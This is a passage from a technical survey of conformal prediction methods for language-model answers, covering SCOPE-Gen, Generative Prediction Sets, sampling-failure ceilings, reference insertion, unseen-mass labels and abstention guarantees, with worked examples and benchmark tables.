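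On the two tasks with longer texts, plain counting gave competitive set sizes, but stopping based on the best likelihood wasted fewer samples than counting or summing. A likelihood score is therefore most clearly useful for saving computation, at least for these models.

### SCOPE-Gen: filtering in stages to save checks

CLM can take a lot of human work when people have to judge the calibration responses. Different settings keep different responses, so testing them all can require a verdict on every response to every calibration prompt, or 12,000 verdicts for 600 prompts with 20 responses each. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) reduces this number with SCOPE-Gen, which finishes sampling before it removes any responses.

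The method has three stages, each with a single threshold. The generation stage draws responses until a running score passes its threshold. The score can be the number of responses, or the sum or maximum of their quality scores plus a small amount for each response. A diversity filter then starts from a random response and repeatedly adds the one that differs most from those already chosen, until the remaining ones are too similar to the chosen ones. Last, a quality filter takes the responses that the diversity filter kept, in order of quality, and stops when the quality falls below its threshold.

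The final set contains an acceptable response only if the generation stage produces one and neither filter removes every acceptable response. The probability of success is therefore the product of three factors: the probability that generation produces an acceptable response, the probability that the diversity filter keeps one if it receives one, and the same conditional probability for the quality filter. Ordinary split conformal prediction can control each factor because each depends on only one threshold.

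For an overall error target of 30%, the main experiments used error rates of about 24.8% for generation and about 3.5% for each filter. The corresponding success rates multiply to 0.752 × 0.965 × 0.965 = 0.70. Generation gets the largest allowance because the model's failures are harder to avoid than the filters' mistakes.

The order in which each stage considers the responses reduces how many a person has to check. Calibration depends only on the position of the first acceptable response, so the person can stop there. If the third of 20 responses is acceptable, they can skip the remaining 17. The drawback is that each stage needs its own part of the calibration data, and a filter can be calibrated only on prompts whose set still contains an acceptable response when it reaches that filter.

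Kladny and colleagues compared the two methods with a target error rate of 30% and 600 calibration prompts, repeating each experiment 300 times. They used the three tasks from the CLM paper, with a cap of 20 samples, and added a fourth, with a cap of 40, in which a model must restore an atom missing from a drug-like molecule. The table gives averages, with CLM's figure first in each pair. A calibration fails when it yields no usable threshold.

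| Task | Checks per calibration prompt | Set size | Failed calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.6 → 2.9 | 2.0 → 1.2 | 0% → 0% |
| X-ray reports | 20 → 4.2 | 14.4 → 7.4 | 24% → 20% |
| News summaries | 20 → 3.5 | 6.7 → 3.7 | 2% → 6% |
| Molecules | 19.3 → 8.6 | 17.4 → 9.4 | 10% → 10% |

Lowering CLM's cap does not achieve the same thing. With a cap of 10 samples, its calibration failed 82% of the time on X-ray reports (usual cap 20) and every time on molecules (usual cap 40). CLM's guarantee has to hold within the cap, both in calibration and in use. SCOPE-Gen can keep sampling past the calibration cap when it answers a new prompt, because nobody needs to check those responses.

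Calibration also took 0.07 seconds on X-ray reports instead of 114, because SCOPE-Gen sets its thresholds one after another rather than searching a grid. This speedup matters less than the checks, which could take a radiologist days.

The reduction in checks is convincing because it follows from the design and appears in all four tasks. The reduction in set size is less certain. CLM's guarantee holds with high probability for the particular calibration set used, which is stronger than SCOPE-Gen's guarantee of marginal coverage. To compare the methods, Kladny and colleagues converted CLM's guarantee into a marginal one. If a setting's failure rate is at most 27.8% with 97% confidence, average coverage is at least 0.722 × 0.97, or 70%. This conversion treats coverage as zero for the remaining 3% of calibration sets, so CLM has to aim for higher coverage than the marginal target requires. Some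 of its extra responses are therefore needed only for the stronger guarantee, which the comparison doesn't take into account. SCOPE-Gen's advantage in set size also depended on the score, and CLM sometimes had smaller sets when both methods used the maximum.

A 70% guarantee is also weak for medical reports. On news summaries and molecules, Kladny and colleagues could not test stricter targets because the models too often failed to produce any acceptable response within the cap. For X-ray reports, requiring all 14 labels to match the radiologist's had left few acceptable reports, so they relaxed the rule to accept reports whose labels had an F1 score above 0.6. Their X-ray task was therefore easier than the one in the CLM paper. The method is meant to save experts' time, but all the verdicts in the experiments came from automatic rules.

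### Generative Prediction Sets: predicting the number of samples

CLM's calibration succeeds or fails for all prompts at once. If a model never finds an acceptable answer to 15% of questions, a user who wants a 10% error rate gets no prediction sets, even for easy questions. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Generative Prediction Sets (GPS), a method that predicts how many samples each prompt will need and abstains if the number is too high.

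The prediction comes from the toy formula, with an estimated probability p for each prompt in place of a known one. A small model learns to estimate p from separate training prompts, using only features of the prompt. Calibration then corrects the prediction:

1. For each calibration prompt, draw up to 25 responses and record the position of the first acceptable one. If there is none, record 26.
2. Calculate how far this position exceeds the number from the toy formula, counting zero if the formula's number was large enough.
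3. Take the threshold of these differences by the rank formula of split conformal prediction. This is the correction.
4. For a new prompt, add the correction to the formula's number. If the total is at most 25, draw that many responses and return the distinct ones. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose the correction is 4 and α is 0.1. A prompt with an estimated p of 0.3 gets 7 + 4 = 11 responses. A prompt with an estimated p of 0.09 would need 25 + 4 = 29, and the method abstains. If the estimates of p are poor, the correction grows and the method abstains more often, but the guarantee still holds. An estimator that gave every prompt the same p would bring back CLM's all-or-nothing behaviour.

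An abstention counts as a success under the guarantee because it is treated as returning every possible text. A method that always abstains would have 100% coverage, so coverage is of little use without the abstention rate.

Shahrokhi and colleagues tested GPS on mathematics problems (MATH and GSM8K), programming tasks (MBPP and DS-1000) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). A program was acceptable if it passed all its tests, and other answers had to match the reference exactly. The models included GPT-4o mini, which solves about 85% of MATH problems within 25 attempts. For a fair comparison with CLM, the researchers tightened GPS's target until it gave the same 95% confidence as CLM for a single calibration set. With 1,250 calibration problems from MATH, this changed a 10% target to 8.1%.

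These results are for GPT-4o mini on MATH, using the version of GPS with the better estimator. The last two columns are calculated from the reported coverage and abstention rates. CLM's abstention rate is the share of trials in which no setting passed, and the range covers its four variants.

| Target error rate | CLM abstains | GPS abstains | GPS set has a right answer | GPS set has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
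| 10% | 100% | 29% | 64% | 7% |
| 15% | 100% | 16% | 72% | 12% |
| 20% | 90–92% | 7% | 76% | 17% |
| 25% | 1% | 3% | 75% | 22% |

At targets of 10% and 15%, GPS answers most problems, while CLM answers none. The table also shows that tightening GPS's target from 20% to 10% cuts the share of sets with no right answer from 17% to 7%, but the share of problems for which the user gets a right answer also falls, from 76% to 64%. The error rate drops because GPS declines more problems, not because the model gets better at mathematics. That may be a good trade-off for someone who can pass the declined problems to a person.

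At a target of 25%, GPS and CLM succeed about equally often, but GPS draws about 11 responses per problem, compared with 15 to 24 for the CLM variants, even though it doesn't use the content of the responses to decide how many to draw. GPS can therefore request them all at once, which is faster on modern hardware than CLM's one-at-a-time sampling.

The estimator accounts for most of the benefit. The better version uses a language model's internal activations as the model processes the prompt. GPT-4o mini does not expose its activations, so Shahrokhi and colleagues took them from Phi-2, a much smaller open model. A simpler version, which uses only the likelihood of the prompt's wording, abstained on every MATH problem at the 10% and 15% targets. On MBPP, with only 150 training examples, the better version also abstained on every problem at the 10% target.

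Further sampling adds little for some models. On TriviaQA at the 10% target, GPS drew 25 responses for each question it answered, and these contained fewer than two distinct answers on average. The experiment used a low temperature, which makes a model repeat its most likely answer, so 25 draws found hardly more answers than two would have. GPS still abstained on 61% of the questions. Other methods try to estimate how much probability the model gives to answers that have not yet appeared, but GPS and CLM do not.

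GPS does not always outperform CLM either. With Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and a target of 25%, GPS abstained on 83% of questions, while CLM found no valid setting in only 8% to 9% of trials. At a target of 30%, neither abstained. When the target is close to the limit of what a model can achieve, small differences in calibration determine whether users get an answer, so a comparison at a single target can favour either method.

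## When no sampled answer is acceptable: proofs and measurements

A prediction set contains only responses from the candidate set, so it has no acceptable response when the candidate set has none. Coverage therefore cannot exceed one minus the sampling-failure rate.

This two-line proof does not depend on the score, the threshold or the calibration data. If no sampled answer is acceptable for 20% of prompts, coverage is at most 80%, even with a score that always ranks acceptable answers first. The same limit applies to Conformal Language Modeling and SCOPE-Gen when their calibration fails.

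When no sampled answer is acceptable, the theorem behind split conformal prediction still holds, but it no longer guarantees how often the set contains an acceptable answer. It bounds the probability that a new prompt's score falls within the threshold. A calibration prompt with no acceptable candidate has no score, so it is usually given the worst possible one. Suppose this happens to 20 of 99 calibration prompts and α is 0.1. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, which is one of the 20 worst, so the procedure returns every candidate. A new prompt with no acceptable candidate also gets the worst score, which is within the threshold, so the prompt counts as covered although its set contains no acceptable answer.

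### How close real models come to the ceiling

Azizi measured both sides of the inequality using CAELUM, a method that has a model reword each question five ways, samples ten answers to each version and groups the 50 answers into clusters by meaning. A cluster's score is the share of answers that fall in larger clusters, adjusted for how much the answers disagree. Three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,104 questions from six datasets, with a coverage target of 90%. The table shows their coverage on test questions.

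| Dataset | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (synthetic instructions, some ambiguous) | 93.5% | 85.9% | 93.5% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| OpenNQ (search queries) | 70.0% | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| AmbigQA (search queries, some ambiguous) | 66.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| PopQA (facts about well-known and obscure subjects) | 53.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% |
| SimpleQA (facts chosen to defeat GPT-4) | 36.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |

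In 16 of the 18 cells, coverage equals the share of test questions whose reference answer matched a sampled cluster, to the last reported digit. The exceptions are Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B on AmbigInst, where the samples contained the reference for 100% and 88% of questions, respectively. Each test set had only about 60 to 150 questions, so the percentages are rough estimates of how these models would do on new questions. The small test sets don't affect the equality, because both numbers come from the same questions.

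Coverage matches the ceiling so exactly because the procedure returned nearly all the sampled answers. In a related experiment that also included two larger models, about 98% of the prediction sets contained every sampled cluster. The sets were still small. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B's sets averaged 1.8 clusters, because its 50 answers to a question usually had only one or two different meanings. Almost two thirds of these sets did not contain the right answer, so a user who took a short list as a sign of confidence would be misled.

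Larger models did somewhat better. Qwen3-14B reached 82% on TriviaQA and 37% on SimpleQA, and Qwen3-32B reached 86% and 39%. These figures are not strictly comparable with the table, because a judge model had re-examined the answers that the original matching rule rejected. A separate comparison used the same rule and number of samples for each model. Over all six datasets, the share of questions whose reference answer was sampled rose from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-32B. All these models are small by the standards of late 2026. The strongest current models would presumably fail less often on the same questions, but their own failure rate still sets a ceiling.

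Sampling more answers also had limited benefit. Azizi compared 5 answers per question with 50 on the 26 combinations of model and dataset that had the most room to improve. The share of questions with a reference answer among the samples rose by 3 to 14 percentage points. Going from 5 answers to 10 added 2.2 points on average, but going from 40 to 45 added only 0.3. On PopQA, the share was no higher than 57% for any model, even with 50 answers.

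Passing difficult questions to a larger model rarely helped either. When Azizi used Qwen3-32B as a fallback on PopQA, at most 1.3% of the questions that would otherwise have gone unanswered got a set containing the right answer. Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. For any two of the three smaller models, the reference answer was in both models' samples or in neither on about 81% of questions, compared with the 50% to 53% expected if they failed independently. These results are consistent with the models not knowing the answers, though Azizi notes that they don't prove it.

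### The ceiling depends on the matching rule

The sampling-failure rate depends on the admission function as well as the model. Azizi kept the generated answers of Qwen3-8B fixed and changed only the encoder, the model that turns sentences into numbers for clustering and matching. With the default encoder, 78% of TriviaQA questions had a matching cluster. The share was 94% with a second encoder and 100% with a third, which put all the answers to a question in one cluster and matched that cluster to the reference. Measured coverage then rose to 100% with one cluster per set. The same encoder also gave 100% on PopQA, where the default gave 54%. A coverage figure above the expected ceiling may therefore mean only that the matching rule no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

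Even the default rule is lenient. One of its tests accepts any answer with a word overlap (ROUGE-L) above 0.15, so "Louisville, Kentucky" would match the reference "Hodgenville, Kentucky", with an overlap of 0.5. Azizi had a judge model review 4,118 cases that the rule had rejected. The judge found 168 matches, but a second judge agreed with only 73 of them. No one checked the matches that the rule had accepted, so the audit doesn't show how often the rule was too lenient, and true coverage may be lower than the table suggests.

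### Selecting questions that the model can probably answer

If failures concentrate on recognisable kinds of question, a system could promise coverage only for the others. Azizi trained a simple classifier to predict, from a question's wording alone, whether the samples would contain the reference answer, then set the threshold using only the calibration questions that the classifier selected. Azizi proves that if sampling fails on a share ρ of the selected questions, coverage among them is at least 1 − α − ρ and at most 1 − ρ. Sampling failures therefore still limit coverage within the selected group unless the classifier is very accurate.

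Average coverage was 0.74 among selected questions, noticeably higher than the 0.65 over all questions but still well short of 0.9. The averages leave out evaluations in which the classifier did little better than guessing on the calibration data. Dropping unsuccessful classifiers this way uses the calibration labels twice, and Azizi points out that the theorem then no longer applies.

A separate audit kept every classifier and used labels that a judge model had corrected. It shows what greater selectivity costs:

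| Classifier's cut-off | Questions selected | Selected questions with the reference in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 84% |

Even a system that rejected 80% of questions could not have reached 90% coverage on the rest. Using the popularity of each PopQA question's subject improved the predictions, but the selected group still had a failure rate of 24%.

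### Discarding calibration prompts without an acceptable candidate

The simplest fix is Azizi's conditional guarantee, which is calibrated only on prompts where at least one sampled answer is acceptable and covers only new prompts that also meet this condition. Qwen3-8B meets it on 36.7% of SimpleQA questions, so a 90% conditional guarantee amounts to 0.9 × 36.7% = 33% over all questions.

Discarding failures also makes the threshold stricter. In the example with 99 calibration prompts and 20 failures, 79 prompts remain, and the threshold is the 72nd smallest of their scores. The resulting lists cover 90% of successful prompts, or about 72% of all prompts. Keeping the failures would make the procedure return every candidate and cover about 80% of all prompts. Discarding them shortens the lists but removes some right answers that the model had sampled.

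Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, also object that two earlier methods assume every new prompt will have an acceptable candidate if every calibration prompt has one. This does not follow, because a model that fails on 3% of prompts has about a 5% chance of showing no failures on 99 calibration prompts.

### Inserting the reference answer

*COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the calibration prompts by adding the reference answer to the candidate set whenever the model did not produce it. The model then computes each candidate's token likelihood given the question. A softmax function converts the likelihoods of all the candidates for that question into shares that add up to one, and each candidate's nonconformity score is one minus its share.

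Wang and colleagues measured coverage of 87% to 97% across six models and four datasets, with a 90% target and only five samples per question. However, they insert the reference answer into the test questions' candidate sets as well, so their coverage figure is the share of test questions whose reference passes the threshold, even if the researchers inserted it.

A real user has no reference to insert. If the model samples the reference, insertion changes nothing, so the user gets the same set as in the experiment. If the model doesn't sample it, the user's set cannot contain it. The method therefore guarantees the user coverage of at least 1 − α minus the sampling-failure rate. With α = 0.1 and a failure rate of 20%, the guarantee is 70%, and coverage still cannot exceed 80%.

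The missing reference also changes the scores of the wrong answers, because the shares must add up to one. Suppose a model samples two wrong answers with likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.2, and the reference has a likelihood of 0.01. The more likely wrong answer scores 0.58 in the experiment, which includes the reference, but 0.43 for a user, who doesn't have it. Lower scores are better, so more wrong answers can enter the set on prompts where none of the model's sampled answers is acceptable.

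LofreeCP, a baseline in the same paper that does not insert references, scores sampled responses by how often they occur and how similar they are. With Llama-2-7B, it covered between 64% and 65% of TriviaQA questions at every target from 68% to 75%. Wang and colleagues attribute this shortfall to questions whose reference was not among the samples. Their own method can be useful for comparing the uncertainty of different models on a benchmark, where every question has a reference, but it does not provide the stated coverage to someone asking a new question.

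### Estimating the lowest achievable error rate

Li and colleagues accept that the error rate has a lower limit and try to tell the user what it is. They define this limit as the probability of sampling failure and estimate it from n calibration prompts as the number of failures divided by n + 1. According to their theorem, the method meets any target error rate at or above this level.

The calibration rule asks for slightly more. It looks for a threshold at which

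(number of calibration prompts not covered + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the new prompt failing. Even the most lenient threshold leaves all the sampling failures uncovered, so the rule has a solution only if α is at least the estimated level plus 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration prompts and 20 failures, the estimated level is 20%. The theorem then guarantees an error rate of at most 20%, but no threshold satisfies the rule for any α below 21%. The proof assumes that a threshold exists, so the theorem's condition should include the additional 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration prompts, this correction is only 0.1 percentage points.

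A larger problem is that the estimate depends on which calibration set the user draws. Suppose the true failure rate is 22% and the target is 20%, so no method can meet the target. With 99 independent calibration prompts, the rule finds a threshold whenever there are 19 or fewer failures, which happens about 30% of the time. That user would believe the target was achievable, yet at least 22% of future prompts would fail. Protecting against this requires an upper confidence limit on the failure rate, as in the hypothesis tests of Conformal Language Modeling.

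Reporting the level is still useful, even though it doesn't improve coverage. It can stop someone from asking for an error rate that the model cannot achieve, and it shows whether drawing more samples or choosing another model would be worth the expense.

### Splitting the error into two parts

MiRD separates sampling failure from selection failure, which occurs when the candidate set contains an acceptable response but the threshold removes it. Writing p for the probability of sampling failure and s for the probability of selection failure given that sampling succeeded, the total error rate is

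p + (1 − p) × s.

If calibration keeps s at or below α, the total is at most α + (1 − α)p. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%.

Hu and colleagues bound p by the average of (number of calibration failures + 1)/(N + 1) over calibration sets, where N is the number of calibration prompts. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which makes the new prompt as likely to fail as any other, and the new prompt can add at most one failure to the count. To check the bound, they randomly split 8,000 TriviaQA questions into equal calibration and test sets 500 times. The table gives the failure rates of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the test questions. The similarity rules accept a response if its similarity to the reference exceeds the cut-off. The entailment rule accepts a response if one of the two entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

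| Admission function | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Similarity above 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Similarity above 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Entailment | 17.8% | 13.8% | 10.7% |

At 20 samples, raising the similarity cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the failure rate from 0.4% to 7.6% for the same responses. Quadrupling the number of samples cuts the failure rate by little more than half at most. A user with a 10% target could meet it with five samples under the loosest rule but not with 20 under the entailment rule. The choice of rule also matters more than a large change in model size. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct failed on 4.5% of questions under the entailment rule, ten times the rate of the 8B model under the loosest similarity rule.

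The bound was always just above the measured failure rate, usually by a few hundredths of a percentage point, as expected when one dataset is split randomly in half.

MiRD's guarantee for selection failure requires more than exchangeable data. On calibration prompts, MiRD scores the reference answer, whether or not the model sampled anything like it. On a new prompt, the relevant score is the lowest among the acceptable sampled responses, and the guarantee covers only prompts with at least one such response. Hu and colleagues assume that, given that such a response exists, the new prompt's score is exchangeable with all the calibration scores, and they acknowledge that this does not follow from exchangeable prompts.

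The assumption cannot hold for the score they actually use if sampling ever fails. A response's score is one minus the share of samples in its cluster. With five samples, an acceptable sampled response scores at most 0.8, because its cluster has at least one member. Calibration prompts on which sampling failed score 1, which a successful new prompt can never score.

Hu and colleagues give a supplementary argument that the guarantee holds. Including the failed calibration prompts with the highest possible score can only raise the threshold, so the prediction sets contain everything they would have contained if those prompts had been discarded. Discarding them already gives a valid guarantee for successful prompts.

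For this score, the total error bound is also looser than necessary. Suppose α is 0.1 and 5 of 99 calibration prompts are failures with a score of 1, while the rest score lower. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, which belongs to a successful prompt. By the ordinary ranking argument, a new prompt, successful or not, scores at or below this threshold at least 90% of the time. A failed prompt scores 1, which is above the threshold, so failures are already included in the total error rate of at most 10%. The formula counts them again and allows about 14.5%. Once failures make up more than a share α of the calibration set, the threshold becomes 1 and the procedure returns every candidate, as CAELUM did, so the total error is p. The decomposition is therefore more useful for finding the cause of errors than for bounding their total. It can show, for example, that most errors are sampling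 failures, which a better score cannot fix.

### Adding an "everything else" label

A classifier can always reach its target coverage because it can return every label. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) restores this option for text with a method called CPQ, which can add a special label, "everything else", to stand for all the answers the model has not sampled. A set counts as correct if it contains the right answer or this label. The guarantee then holds for any target, however poor the model. But from the label the user learns only that the answer might be something else, so a method is best judged by how rarely it needs the label.

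CPQ decides when to use the label by estimating the unseen mass, which is the probability that another sample would have a meaning not seen so far. The Good–Turing estimate is

unseen mass ≈ N₁ / t,

where t is the number of samples and N₁ is the number of clusters with exactly one member. To see why this works, imagine setting aside each sample in turn and asking whether its meaning appears among the others. The answer is no exactly when the sample is alone in its cluster, so the share of such samples estimates how often a fresh sample would be new.

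Suppose ten samples form clusters of sizes 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three clusters have a single member, so the estimated unseen mass is 3/10 = 0.3.

Noorani and colleagues also estimate how much one further sample would change this figure. A cluster with probability q is still unseen after t samples with probability (1 − q)^t, and the next sample then finds it with probability q. When that happens, the unseen mass falls by q. The expected fall is therefore the sum of q²(1 − q)^t over all clusters. The expected number of clusters with exactly two members is the sum of t(t − 1)/2 × q²(1 − q)^(t−2), which has nearly the same form. Writing N₂ for the observed number of such clusters, this gives

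change per further sample ≈ −2N₂ / t².

In the example, only one cluster has two members, so the change is −2/100 = −0.02. An eleventh sample should therefore reduce the unseen mass from about 0.30 to about 0.28. CPQ stops sampling when the expected reduction falls below a cut-off, which is chosen on separate data to meet an average sampling budget.

To build the set, CPQ scores each sampled answer as one minus its estimated probability, and the label as two minus the unseen mass. In this example, the unseen mass is 0.3, so the label scores 1.7. Sampled answers score at most 1, so the label always ranks behind them and enters the set only when the calibrated threshold is high. If a calibration prompt's reference answer was not sampled, CPQ records the label's score for that prompt. The usual ranking argument then applies, so the guarantee holds even if the unseen mass is badly estimated,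 but a bad estimate makes CPQ use the label on the wrong prompts.

Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with Conformal Language Modeling and SCOPE-Gen on three tasks, giving each method the same average number of samples. On GSM8K, with Mixtral-8x7B and a 95% target, CPQ used the label in 16% of its sets, compared with 70% for Conformal Language Modeling and 61% for SCOPE-Gen. On a task of naming shapes from drawing instructions, with a 60% target, the figures were 7%, 40% and 38%, in the same order. On questions about dates, with a 70% target, they were closer together, at 25%, 32% and 51%.

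These comparisons somewhat favour CPQ, because neither of the other methods was designed to use such a label and Noorani and colleagues had to add it. The experiments were also small. The one on GSM8K used 300 problems, half of them for calibration, and CPQ's figure of 16% had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across random splits. CPQ's advantage on the first two tasks is still large enough to suggest that it is worth deciding for each prompt when to use the label.

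The unseen mass may not be the right signal for that decision. It estimates the probability that the model would generate an answer not yet sampled, whereas the user needs to know whether the right answer is missing. The two agree if the model's probabilities match the true ones, which Noorani and colleagues assume when they derive the method. But if a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the estimated unseen mass is zero even though the right answer is missing.

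Azizi later tested the signal on 29 combinations of model and dataset, using the AUROC, which here is the probability that a prompt with a sampling failure gets a higher warning score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5. The Good–Turing estimate scored 0.55, a measure of disagreement among answers to the same rewording scored 0.70, and a detector trained on data from the other combinations scored 0.78.

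Such a weak signal leads to many unnecessary warnings. With a 90% target and 50 samples per question, CPQ's calibration step added the label to 85% of prediction sets, compared with 46% for Azizi's detector. Only 38% of CPQ's labels fell on prompts where sampling had failed, compared with 57% of the detector's. Azizi was comparing CPQ with Azizi's own method, and left out CPQ's rule for choosing the number of samples. Still, CPQ's poor result is to be expected when a model's 50 answers to a factual question often share one or two meanings. Arithmetic mistakes may produce many different numbers, which would make the unseen mass more informative on GSM8K. For short factual questions, the evidence favours a detector trained on examples of failure.

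### Abstaining instead of returning a set

A system can also give a single answer when it seems reliable and otherwise decline, so it doesn't have to sample an acceptable response for every prompt. The guarantee should then limit the error rate among the answers it gives. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier method by Yadkori and colleagues that instead bounds the probability that the system both answers and is wrong. This probability can be low even when many of the answers given are wrong. For example, it is only 10% for a system that answers 20% of questions and gets half of those answers wrong.

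The guarantee of Xu and colleagues avoids this problem because it concerns only the answers that the system gives. They choose a cut-off on an uncertainty score so that the system answers a set share of prompts, then apply Bayes' rule:

P(correct | answered) = P(answered | correct) × P(correct) / P(answered).

Suppose the model is right on 60% of 1,000 calibration prompts, and the system answers half of all prompts while keeping at least 75% of the correct responses. The lower bound on the share of its answers that are correct is then about 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 90%. But the 60% is an estimate, and if the true figure is 57%, which is within ordinary sampling error for 1,000 prompts, the bound falls to about 85%.

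Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow for this kind of sampling error. For each possible cut-off, they count how many calibration responses the system would give and how many of those are wrong. They then calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate and choose the most lenient cut-off whose limit is at most α. If no cut-off qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

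Suppose a cut-off lets through 200 calibration responses, of which 10 are wrong, so the measured error rate is 5%. The simpler of the two confidence limits adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2 × 200)) to this rate, where δ is the accepted risk of a misleading calibration set. For δ = 0.05, the limit is 13.7%. The exact binomial limit is tighter, at about 8%.

Their theorem applies to K cut-offs fixed in advance, with a Bonferroni correction that replaces δ with δ/K. It does not cover their printed algorithm, which takes its cut-offs from the calibration scores and tests each at the full δ. With 100 cut-offs, the correction would raise the simpler limit in the example from 13.7% to 18.8%, which could change whether a system meets its target. Fixed sequence testing, starting from the strictest cut-off, could avoid most of this increase.

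Sampling failure also limits how many questions a system can answer reliably. Qwen3-8B's samples contained the reference answer for 36.7% of SimpleQA questions. If a system built on those samples must be right on at least 90% of the questions it answers, it can answer at most 0.367/0.9 = 41% of the SimpleQA questions, even if it can return every candidate. To reach 41%, it would also have to identify nearly perfectly which questions the model had failed on.

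## Benchmark experiments with likelihood and agreement scores

A prediction set can't contain a correct answer if none was sampled, which limits the coverage it can reach. For coverage targets below that limit, the score determines how many answers the set needs. Most benchmark experiments score an answer either by the probability the model gives it or by its agreement with other answers sampled for the same prompt.

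### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions need no sampling, because the options already list every possible answer. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tested LLaMA-13B on 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options each. They rescaled the model's next-token probabilities for the letters A to D to sum to one. An option's nonconformity score was one minus its probability. They averaged the probabilities over ten prompts, each with a different example question, because small changes to a prompt can shift them.

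Each subject's questions were randomly split in half 100 times, with one half used for calibration and the other for testing. With a 90% coverage target, the average set size ranged from 2.4 options in marketing to 3.7 in formal logic. With four options per question, random scores would need sets averaging 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 options to reach the same coverage. The model's probabilities were therefore no better than random scores in formal logic, and hardly better in college chemistry and machine learning, where sets averaged 3.6 options. Coverage still reached the target in all three subjects.

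Using a better model can shrink the prediction sets more than refining the score does. In *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026), sets built with the ordinary score averaged 2.56 options for a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 2.07 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper's new score made the sets of four models only 3% to 7% smaller. An attempt in the same paper to adapt Conformal Language Modeling to MMLU did not produce valid sets, so listing the options seems to work better than sampling when they can be listed.

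Some commercial services return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) uses these to score medical exam options for GPT models. For models whose token probabilities are unavailable, *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (Ye, 2025) counts how often the model picks each option.

The sets can also serve as an intermediate step. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) removes the options outside the set and asks the model again, so a set of C and D turns a four-option question into a choice between two. Final accuracy cannot exceed the sets' coverage, because the model can no longer choose a correct option that the first step removed. A higher coverage target removes fewer correct options but also leaves more wrong ones.

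### The likelihood of a whole answer

For free text, the simplest score uses the token likelihood of the whole response, which penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a likelihood of 0.59 and a fifty-token answer has 0.005. Full length normalisation takes the n-th root of the likelihood of an n-token answer, which gives 0.9 for both. The milder adjustment in Conformal Language Modeling gives 0.68 and 0.25, so the short answer still scores higher.

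Full normalisation has the opposite fault, because one doubtful word lowers the value of a long answer only slightly. Suppose one token in each answer is an invented name with a probability of 0.05. The five-token answer's normalised value falls from 0.90 to 0.50, but the fifty-token answer's falls only to 0.85. A long answer with one invented name can therefore score better than a short, correct answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8.

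Likelihood scores also split the probability of a meaning among its wordings. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and gives "Sydney" 0.30. The right meaning has a total probability of 0.60, but the most likely response is the wrong one. Adding the likelihoods within each semantic cluster fixes this.

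Neither correction helps when the model assigns a higher probability to a false answer than to the true one. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" differs from the true sentence by one word, so if the model assigns Sydney a higher probability than Canberra, the false sentence has the higher likelihood under any normalisation.

### Why coverage of the next token says little about an answer

Some researchers apply conformal prediction to one token at a time, which avoids scoring whole answers. In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) examined nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, a common way of generating text that draws each token from the smallest group of tokens whose total probability exceeds p. They asked whether, with p = 0.9, the group contains the actual next token 90% of the time.

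Ravfogel and colleagues ran OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, which gave about 246,000 next-token predictions. For each prediction, they took the smallest group of most likely tokens whose total probability reached p. These groups contained the actual token less often than p, especially where the model's probabilities were most concentrated, and larger models did slightly worse. The researchers then calibrated p separately for ten levels of concentration. Neighbouring tokens are not exchangeable, so they repeated the calibration with one token per sentence and got similar results. Text generated with the calibrated values scored about the same on two automatic quality measures as text generated with a fixed p of 0.9.

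Even with perfect calibration, these sets would reveal little about a whole answer. If each of 20 tokens is in its set 90% of the time, and the misses are independent, all 20 are in their sets only 12% of the time. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for the whole sequence without assuming independence requires about 99.5% coverage at each position. Even with just four tokens in each set, there are about 10¹² combinations. The calibration also assumes that the preceding text is the original human-written text, whereas a model answering a question continues its own text, including any mistakes.

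The size of a token set also reflects uncertainty about wording as well as facts. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, the set after "The capital of France is" contains "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". The last three could all lead to a correct sentence. With Gemma-2B and an ordinary score, the sets averaged 847 tokens. Removing tokens that the model practically never uses reduced the average to 142, and also sharpening the probabilities reduced it to 4.3. The smaller sets are easier to read, but they still concern the next token of a reference text.

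### Measuring agreement among samples

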